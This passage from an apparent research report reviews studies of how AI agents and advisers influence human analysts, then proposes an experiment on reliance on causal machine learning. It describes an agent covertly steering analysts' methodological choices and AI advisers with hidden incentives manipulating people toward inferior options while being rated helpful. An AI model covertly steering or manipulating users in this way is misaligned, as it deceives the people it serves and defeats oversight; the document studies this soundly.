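| Yield per operating cost, difference-in-differences | 2.5%: discontinue | 0.5%: discontinue |

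With a threshold of 3–4%, four of the eight analyses support the programme. An analyst recommends rollout if at least two of their three choices favour it. If the agent favours the pro-rollout option for all three choices, and analysts follow it 86% of the time, independently for each choice, about 95% of them will recommend rollout. If it favours the opposite three options, about 5% will. The agent doesn't have to mention the recommendation in either case.

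The trial produced a similar result. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from which options the agent favoured on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%, or about ten fewer of the 50 people. The true gain may be smaller, because a model tested on the same 50 people it was fitted to will slightly beat the majority guess even if the options the agent was randomly assigned to favour had no effect. But a simple model is unlikely to gain 21 points that way. The agent probably influenced the recommendation more through the analytical decisions than directly, where the estimated effect was 17 points but uncertain.

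Tests of how officials respond to a regression or a causal forest usually start with a finished estimate. In this trial, much of the influence came earlier, when the analyst and the agent were choosing which estimate to produce. An official would have seen an ordinary number with a confidence interval, so a test that started there would miss that influence.

### What participants said about the agent's influence

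Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but nobody suspected that the agent's favoured options had been picked at random. People who chose the agent's favoured option every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

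These answers are weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence than they appear. People asked to justify using difference-in-differences normally give a statistical reason, and they probably wouldn't name a colleague who had suggested it either. Some of their arguments would also match the agent's by coincidence, because the standard arguments for these methods are in textbooks, although coincidence is a less likely explanation for near-verbatim repetition. A fairer estimate of the overlap would subtract how often people use the same arguments without having heard them from the agent.

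The ownership rating may be roughly accurate for the last step, making the recommendation. The agent's favouring of one option had at most an uncertain direct effect on that step, so many participants probably did reach their recommendation themselves, though they based it on an estimate the agent had helped to shape.

A ministry that asks analysts to disclose how they used AI would have learned little from these reports, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found nothing wrong with the options the agent favoured. Turner suggests that analysts should be able to explain why each choice suits their question and how the conclusion would change if they had chosen the alternative. In the invented cooperative, that would mean showing the board all eight results.

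### Whether an uninstructed agent would have the same influence

Herdağdelen and colleagues instructed the agent to favour one option, whereas an ordinary coding agent has no such instruction. This is probably the most important limitation of the 86% result. An uninstructed agent might present both options fairly and have much less influence. It might also write the code for one option without mentioning the other, which would leave the analyst no recommendation to disagree with.

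When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Agents therefore consistently favour certain options on these questions, though this test didn't measure how strongly an uninstructed agent argues for them.

In the trial, a coin flip pushed half the participants each way. The effect could be more serious outside the trial if an agent consistently favoured the same options. If analysts working alone split evenly and independently on each of the four analytical decisions, only one in 16 would arrive at any particular combination. If they all used an agent with the same four preferences and followed it 86% of the time, about 55% would make all four choices it favoured. A minister who received several evaluations that agreed might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

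Other experiments give conflicting results on how easily an agent's preferences change. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave coding agents an anti-immigration belief before a statistical analysis. The agents' average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for one of them, while human analysts' estimates shifted in the direction of their beliefs. But *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' conclusions from the same medical evidence differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the framing agreed with what the model already expected. Perhaps an agent responds more to its own expectations about a subject than to an opinion a user gives it.

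The medical experiment also suggests that analysts can reduce the agent's influence by making more of the choices themselves before using it. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified that the goal was the total causal effect. It fell to 54, which is still large, when the prompt also identified which variables came after the exposure. Adjusting for those variables can hide part of an effect.

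The farm trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but not farming, and someone who had spent years evaluating farm programmes might already have firm views on weighting. Just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but with 50 people the trial could have detected only large differences.

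The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, so they could in principle have chosen it after seeing some results. This calls for caution about the borderline estimates. It matters much less for the main result, since hardly any reasonable way of comparing the two randomly assigned conditions would turn no effect into 72 points. Anthropic also makes the agent, but a finding that its product quietly steers experts does not obviously serve its commercial interests.

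### Serious errors without the agent

Working without the agent would remove its influence but might also make the analysis worse. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI contained a serious flaw in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

The 55% could come from as few as 11 people, six of whom produced flawed analyses, and the 95% confidence interval would then run from about 28% to 79%. Even so, a difference between six out of 11 and three out of 50 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The agent seems to have prevented many outright mistakes, much as the flight-simulator aid raised students' total scores while causing some errors of its own. If a ministry banned agents to protect its analysts' independence, their analyses could be wrong more often.

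### Professionals who missed a circular model

Agents can also introduce mistakes of their own. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left. The written instructions pointed out that this information was missing.

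In pilot tests, an agent that received only these instructions made up the missing information from the other variables, then used the same variables to predict it. For example, it might label people who work long hours and rarely meet their manager as leavers, then find that hours and meetings predict leaving. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate, but only because it has recovered the rule the agent used to create the labels.

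Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Two of the experts noticed the circularity in their own model, but none of the less expert participants did. Expertise helped only the participants who applied it to their analysis. Experts scored 51% on average on questions about their own analysis, compared with 22% for the others, yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One experienced data scientist handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

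Participants who understood their analysis well completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. Two designers finished all the work but could explain none of it. The time limit must have made this trade-off more severe, because job applicants had several days for the same task. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better.

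Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, which seems right because the study had 20 participants, all from one company, who rated their own expertise. Everyone used the agent for the main task, so we can't tell how many would have built a circular model without it. Serious flaws were much more common than the 6% in the farm trial. This could be because the task included a deliberate trap, which the farm task apparently didn't, some participants had little training in statistics, the time was shorter, and the model was different.

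The two studies need different checks. Someone who understands prediction can find a circular model by reading the code, given enough time. Yield per hectare was not a wrong outcome, so reading the code would not reveal it as an error. An AI reviewer won't reliably catch even the circular model. The one that graders used to help score the participants' work sometimes missed it.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

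The agent in the farm trial argued honestly for defensible options. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment in *PNAS* in which some AI advisers had a hidden incentive to recommend a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The scenarios were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a fight with a friend. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. One adviser was neutral. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular inferior option and none for the best one. A third had the same objective plus a set of known persuasion tactics.

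The advisers with a hidden objective shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 points in the emotional ones. The persuasion tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Because these options were worse, the shifts show over-reliance in the ordinary sense, which the farm trial could not measure. People may resist advice more when it is bad, which would fit the smaller shifts, but the experiments differ too much in participants and tasks for the gap between 38 and 72 points to be good evidence of that.

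Most participants still found the advisers helpful.

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial | Called helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and persuasion tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The ratings contain some information, since the neutral adviser scored highest in both settings. But an organisation with one adviser and one satisfaction score could not tell whether its adviser was neutral, because a score of 87% could come from a neutral adviser in the emotional scenarios or a misaligned one in the financial scenarios. Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without prompting. The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had participants' personality profiles and at least ten turns of conversation, so a brief exchange about a real purchase might go differently.

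### How many researchers use coding agents

The farm trial matters more if analysts commonly work this way. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The latter share was 39% among economists, who are probably the most similar to ministry analysts. Among agent users, 97% had AI generate code, and asking it for advice about methods was also common.

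Use then rose quickly. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), reports that regular use had reached 40% in October. Both figures probably overstate use among social scientists generally, because the researchers recruited people for a study that offered access to an agent.

In another experiment in the follow-up, 400 researchers who had not adopted coding agents received two months of free access. They became more likely than a control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks (39% against 28%). After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. The increased use of AI for robustness checks matters here because rerunning an analysis with a different outcome or weighting is how a researcher would discover that a conclusion depends on those choices. An agent makes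 such reruns easy, but the analyst still has to ask for them, and in the farm trial many didn't.

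## How to design an experiment on causal machine learning for policy analysts

Every analyst in the farm trial worked with the same AI agent, and only the options it favoured varied at random. The trial therefore couldn't test Rehill and Biddle's conjecture that causal machine learning biases its users more than regression does. To test that, researchers need to show analysts the same numbers, labelled sometimes as causal machine learning and sometimes as regression, and know which numbers are wrong. This report proposes the design below. Its follow rates are invented, and the sample sizes depend on them.

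### Dividing training places in an invented ministry

Each analyst decides 24 short cases for an invented ministry. In each case, the analyst divides 100 places on a training course between two groups of unemployed people, such as those over 50 and those under 30. The aim is to have as many people as possible in work a year later. Analysts read a description of the course, a note from a local employment office and, in most versions of the experiment, an analysis that estimates the course's effect on each group.

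The researchers simulate the data, so they know the true effects. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes an AI agent that its developers tested on simulated data and on real data from an American job-training programme, where a randomised experiment had found an average earnings gain of $1,794. That result is so well known that they had to check whether the agent was reciting it. Many policy analysts would recognise it too, which is a good reason to use invented programmes.

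Each case has a right and a wrong version of the analysis, and each analyst sees one at random. Suppose the course raises employment by 12 percentage points among people over 50, mostly by getting them job interviews, and by 6 points among people under 30, for other reasons. The right version reports 12 and 6. The wrong version compares people who attended the same number of interviews after the course. This removes most of the course's effect on the older group, so the analysis reports 3 and 6, and the course appears to help the younger group more. An analyst who therefore gives all 100 places to the younger group raises the number of people in work by 6 instead of 12.

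Statisticians call a variable like this a bad control. Adjusting for one is a realistic mistake, and Rehill and Biddle mention finding bad controls as one use of transparency tools. The AI agents in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* could make the same mistake by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication use. Both versions show the list of variables on the screen, so a careful analyst can catch the error.

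Each analyst sees 16 right analyses and eight wrong ones. If half were wrong, the advice would be no better than a coin toss, so ignoring it would be sensible.

### Changing the name without changing the numbers

The main part of the experiment has four groups of analysts. Two groups see the analysis described as a linear regression, and two see it described as a causal forest. Within each pair, one group gets a table of coefficients and the other gets a list of estimated effects for the two groups of clients. The standard errors are the same throughout. The name matters if analysts follow the causal forest more often in both formats, and the format matters if they follow the list more often under both names.

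To make the labels true, the researchers would run both methods on each simulated dataset and keep only the datasets where the rounded results agree, much as the apartment-price researchers chose apartments for which two models gave the same prediction. A best linear projection can also summarise a causal forest's results as coefficients, so the same table would be accurate under either method's name.

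A fifth group receives the list of estimates as advice from an experienced colleague, who can be fictional, like the ministry. A sixth group receives no analysis, as a baseline. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw the AI's suggestions chose its wrong answers significantly more often than people who did not.

Analysts also need to know what they are trying to achieve. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call behaviour biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers score decisions and how the advice relates to the truth. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only 10 met this standard. In this experiment, the instructions would explain the payment rule, and every analyst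 who receives an analysis would first see the same 12 practice cases with the true effects revealed, including four where the analysis was wrong. This would show them how often the estimates are wrong without telling them to look for bad controls. Seeing errors may put some analysts off the method, but they would see the same record under either name.

### Extra reliance on wrong and right estimates

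An analyst follows the analysis by giving most of the places to the group with the larger estimate. Let $F$ be the share of cases in which analysts do this. The main quantity is how much more often they follow wrong estimates from a causal forest than from a regression:

$$D_{\text{wrong}} = F_{\text{forest, wrong}} - F_{\text{regression, wrong}}$$

The same difference for right estimates, $D_{\text{right}}$, belongs beside it. The invented results below show why.

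| What analysts see | Follow a wrong estimate | Follow a right estimate | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Regression | 30% | 80% | 77% |
| Causal forest | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| Colleague's advice | 40% | 85% | 77% |

The figures for the group without an analysis show how often analysts in that group happen to choose what the analysis would have favoured. The name "causal forest" makes analysts follow the estimates more often, by 15 percentage points when the estimates are wrong ($D_{\text{wrong}}$) and by 5 when they are right ($D_{\text{right}}$). The 10-point difference measures the extra harm done when the estimates are wrong.

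Whether mentioning the forest does harm overall depends on how often the estimates are wrong. If a share $w$ of them are wrong and all mistakes are equally harmful, mentioning the forest causes $15w$ extra mistakes per 100 cases and prevents $5(1-w)$. These are equal when $w$ is 25%. If fewer than 25% of a ministry's estimates are wrong, mentioning the forest would improve its decisions overall, even though its analysts would accept more wrong estimates.

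Analysts follow a colleague's wrong estimates 40% of the time, so 10 points of the 15-point gap between the forest and the regression could reflect reluctance to follow the regression. Only the other 5 suggest that analysts treat a forest differently from advice in general.

### What to record

Researchers need to know what analysts believed before they saw the analysis. Asking them immediately beforehand could change the behaviour under study, because forming one's own judgement first may reduce over-reliance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, faced a similar problem in an experiment with 227 radiologists. In one of their three designs, radiologists assessed the same X-rays with and without AI predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap seems to have worked, because radiologists moved towards predictions they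 saw in the current session but not towards those from an earlier one.

The analysts could decide all 24 cases without an analysis, then decide them again two weeks later. The group that never sees an analysis would also decide twice, to show how many answers change just because people reconsider.

In both sessions, analysts divide the places and state the probability that the older group gains more. Agarwal and colleagues paid some radiologists using a rule that also suits these probabilities. The computer calculates a penalty from the squared distance between the stated probability and the right answer, then draws a random number and awards a fixed bonus ($120 in their experiment) if the number is larger than the penalty. People maximise their chance of winning the bonus by stating what they believe. The incentives did not significantly change the effects of AI in that experiment, but they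 would give analysts a clear goal.

Researchers can calculate the benefit lost from how an analyst divides the places. In the example above, the best allocation puts 12 people into work. An analyst who gives 70 places to the younger group and 30 to the older one gets 7.8 people into work on average, a loss of 4.2. A simple count of followed recommendations would not distinguish this compromise from giving all the places to the younger group.

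Compromises between following and rejecting advice matter in practice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians AI advice on difficult cases. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the advice would have led to an optimal choice in only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these close treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones.

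Finally, the researchers need to test whether analysts can find the bad control. Asking about errors after every case would teach analysts to look for them, so researchers should ask only at the end, using a few new cases. Some of those cases should contain sound analyses, so that researchers can also count false alarms.

### Following too often or at the wrong times

An analyst can lose accuracy by following the analysis too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss caused by the wrong overall amount of reliance separately from the loss caused by poor selection of cases. It compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who sees that person's answer, the algorithm's answer and all the other information, then chooses the answer more likely to be right.

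Ten analysts from the invented results make 240 decisions between them. Suppose they get 75% right in the first session, whichever version of the analysis they will see later. Their first answers then disagree with the analysis in 100 cases, of which the analysts are right in 60 and the analysis in 40. They agree with the analysis in the other 140 cases, and both are right in 120 of them.

The analysts would make 180 right choices if they always kept their own answers and 160 if they always followed the analysis. Guo and colleagues call the better of these, 180, the rational baseline. An ideal decision-maker who checks the list of variables would follow the analysis only in the 40 disagreements where it is right, for a total of 220, the rational benchmark. The difference of 40 right choices is the most that combining the analysts with the analysis could add.

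| | Regression | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right analysis (of 40) | 8 | 16 |
| Switched to a wrong analysis (of 60) | 4 | 16 |
| Right choices (of 240) | 184 | 180 |
| Best possible with the same number of switches | 192 | 212 |
| Reliance loss | 70% | 20% |
| Discrimination loss | 20% | 80% |

These counts match the follow rates above if analysts keep their answers whenever the analysis agrees with them. The regression group switched only 12 times, so even with perfect switches it would have made only 192 right choices. Its reliance loss is (220 − 192)/40, where 220 is the benchmark. Its discrimination loss is (192 − 184)/40, where 184 is the number of right choices it made.

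The two groups have nearly the same accuracy but need different help. The regression group should follow the analysis more often. The forest group switches about as often as it should (32 times, where 40 would be ideal), but half of its switches are to wrong estimates. Telling this group to trust the forest less would reduce those errors but also the 16 useful switches, so it needs a better way to recognise a bad control instead.

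When Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, they found a similar pattern. People relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would hardly have improved on it. A pilot should therefore check that policy analysts know enough to improve on the machine learning analysis in some cases.

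### How much weight analysts give the estimate

The stated probabilities make it possible to measure how people combine an estimate with their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with two weights:

$$\text{log-odds with the AI} = b \times \text{log-likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and allows for any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own has $b = d = 1$. Agarwal and colleagues call $b < d$ automation neglect and $b > d$ automation bias. They use "automation bias" to describe the weight people give an algorithm's evidence, although elsewhere the term describes whether people check it.

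Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the older group gains more. The variable list looks sound, and the analysis provides independent evidence that favours the younger group by 6 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 6 to 3 in favour of the younger group, a 67% chance that it gains more. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. An analyst who used those weights would put the chance at 38% and still favour the older group.

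The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This could explain why their accuracy didn't improve on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved towards its predictions. They did better when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain. In this model, radiologists can do worse with the AI if they count the same evidence twice, but not if they only underweight its prediction.

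Policy analysts could easily do the same if the office's note and the causal forest both draw on one survey. The experiment could test this by basing the note on that survey in half the cases and on separate information in the other half. Researchers could then estimate $b$ for each name, and a higher $b$ for the causal forest would mean that analysts gave the same evidence more weight because of the name. Simulated data also help because researchers would not have to judge accuracy by the average opinion of five experts or estimate the strength of the AI's evidence with another model, as Agarwal and colleagues had to.

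### How many analysts the experiment needs

The sample must be large enough to distinguish 30% from 45%, the invented rates of following wrong estimates. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent decisions needed under each name is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55]}{(0.45 - 0.30)^2} \approx 160$$

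Decisions by the same analyst are not independent, because some people follow advice more readily than others. If each analyst makes eight decisions with wrong estimates, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of $1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$, to 384, or 48 analysts per name. Each analyst's 16 decisions with right estimates don't count towards the 384.

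The experiment would need a larger sample to test whether the name does more harm when estimates are wrong than good when they are right. The difference to detect is 10 points instead of 15, which multiplies the required sample by $(15/10)^2 = 2.25$. That difference also depends on four uncertain percentages instead of two, which multiplies the required sample by about another 1.6. The experiment would therefore need about 580 independent decisions with wrong estimates and 580 with right ones under each name.

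The number of analysts this requires depends on how their rates of following right and wrong estimates are related. If the analysts who follow right estimates most also follow wrong ones most, comparing each person's two rates removes much of the variation, and about 51 analysts per name could be enough. If the two rates are unrelated, the number is about 164. It would be higher still if the analysts who accept right estimates also catch wrong ones, as skilled analysts would. A pilot can measure this relationship, but 164 is a safer starting point than 51.

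Recruiting 328 analysts for the two names alone would be hard. At the response rate of the survey that asked economists to interpret a regression, the researchers would have to send about 3,850 invitations. A smaller experiment could still measure $D_{\text{wrong}}$ well, but a non-significant difference between $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{right}}$ would not show that they are equal.

### Why each analyst should see only one method

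The experiment would need fewer people if each analyst saw some cases labelled "regression" and others labelled "causal forest". Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist read cases under different information conditions because radiologists are expensive to recruit. But an analyst who sees both labels may guess the purpose of the study, and advice on one case can affect decisions on others.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways the treatment of one case could affect the decision in another, contrary to the standard assumption. People may respond more to an algorithm if they see its advice more often. They may respond less if it flags more cases than they can handle, or if they see it make more mistakes.

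Suppose that following every score would raise a judge's detention rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that judges follow a larger share of scores the more often they see them, rising steadily from 30% for a judge who almost never sees them to 70% for one who always does. If two judges each see scores in a random half of their cases, they follow 50% of those scores, and the trial finds an effect of $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ points. If one judge sees every score and the other sees none, the trial finds an effect of $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ points. A court that plans to show every score needs the second estimate. If judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, the first design could instead overstate the effect of showing every score, because judges who see fewer warnings have more capacity to act on each one.

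Raji and Liu simulated these possibilities with data from the Dane County bail trial. Varying how often the simulated judges saw the score changed its estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Because Raji and Liu assumed the judges' behaviour, these results show only how large the problem could be. The original trial found no significant spillover between cases, but Raji and Liu reply that its test could not detect an effect of the share of cases with scores, because it rearranged the order of the scores and kept that share the same.

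The solution is to randomise the policy analysts, as Swiss researchers did with caseworkers. Each analyst sees one name and one format throughout, and isn't told any true effects after the practice cases. The order of the cases is random, so researchers can check whether reliance changes between early and late ones. They could also randomly give some analysts four wrong estimates and others eight, to learn whether seeing more errors makes people more careful with the other estimates.

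### Testing remedies in separate groups

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make people consider the evidence themselves from those that help them judge how reliable the system is. The experiment could test both kinds by adding groups that each see the causal forest's list of estimates with one change. Detecting a drop from 45% to 30% in how often analysts follow wrong estimates would take 48 analysts in the remedy's group and 48 in the comparison group. Testing three remedies makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 64 per group.

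One group would have to decide before seeing the analysis. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people think more carefully. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion.

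When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the three forcing groups agreed with it 48% of the time, while people who saw the suggestion immediately agreed 64% of the time. But people without AI did much better on these meals. They chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with AI and forcing and 8% for people with AI but no forcing. Across all meals, people with AI were about as accurate with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which implies that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

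Another group of participants would see arguments for both options instead of a recommendation. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) discusses a similar proposal by the researcher Miller, in which AI gives people evidence for and against their judgements and leaves the conclusion to them. Related experiments have been disappointing. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), comparing the AI's choice with an alternative left over-reliance about the same, even among people who had decided first. But when the AI was wrong, the alternative was often poor too. In the proposed experiment, only two groups would compete for places, so one of the arguments would always support the right answer.

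The sepsis experiment is another reason for caution. Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to think more independently if they saw several options to consider or options to avoid. Physicians chose optimal treatments in 47.9% of decisions when they saw options to consider and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid, compared with 56.3% when they saw one recommendation and 47.1% without AI. Only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant. Some physicians found it confusing to get conflicting options with similar confidence. Because the physicians received lists and not arguments, the result doesn't show whether arguments would help.

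The last remedy is a plain statement of uncertainty, such as "the data suggest a 60% chance that the older group gains more". In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. A more basic problem for policy analysis is that a standard error doesn't reveal a bad control. With a large dataset, the wrong estimate of 3 points could have a very narrow interval, and showing that interval might make analysts more confident in the wrong estimate. A fair test of this remedy would add cases in which the estimate is wrong by chance and the interval is wide.

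Researchers should also check whether a remedy helps people tell right estimates from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw richer displays followed the AI more often but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

### Moving the experiment into an office

Analysts in an experiment know they are being studied, and a third of the estimates they see are wrong. Errors are probably rarer at work. A second stage could therefore mix a few invented cases into analysts' ordinary work over several months. The analysts would agree to this in advance without knowing which cases were invented, and the researchers would remove those cases before they affected a real decision. This stage would need more analysts because each would see fewer wrong estimates. If each saw only two, detecting the difference between 30% and 45% would take 96 analysts per name instead of 48.

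Some cases could come from real programmes that the ministry has already evaluated in randomised trials with unpublished results. Analysts would see an estimate based only on observational data, and the researchers would compare the analysts' decisions with the trial's result. That result has a margin of error, so it is less certain than the answer in a simulated case, but the data would have the oddities of real records.

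The office study should also let analysts choose whether to open the analysis, because Swiss caseworkers never looked at the estimates for most of their clients. Analysts who share an office discuss their work, so the researchers should randomise whole teams, which again requires more people.

Planting errors in decisions about real clients would be unethical, so a trial on live decisions can vary only the name, the format or the remedy, with the best available estimates in every group. It also can't rely on clients' employment as the main outcome. If a remedy improves the allocation of 10% of places, and each improved place raises the chance of finding work by 6 percentage points, average employment rises by only 0.6 points. If about half of all clients find work, detecting that increase would take about 109,000 clients per group, before allowing for the similarity of decisions within a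 team. Researchers would instead have to measure the analysts' decisions and take the value of better decisions from the earlier stages.

Once the simpler version has worked, researchers could extend it to the choices that come before a finished estimate. They could have an AI agent build each analysis and randomise which option it favours, as in the farm trial. Half the analysts would have an agent that favours a causal forest, and the other half would have one that favours a regression. The researchers could then count how many bad controls reach the final report.
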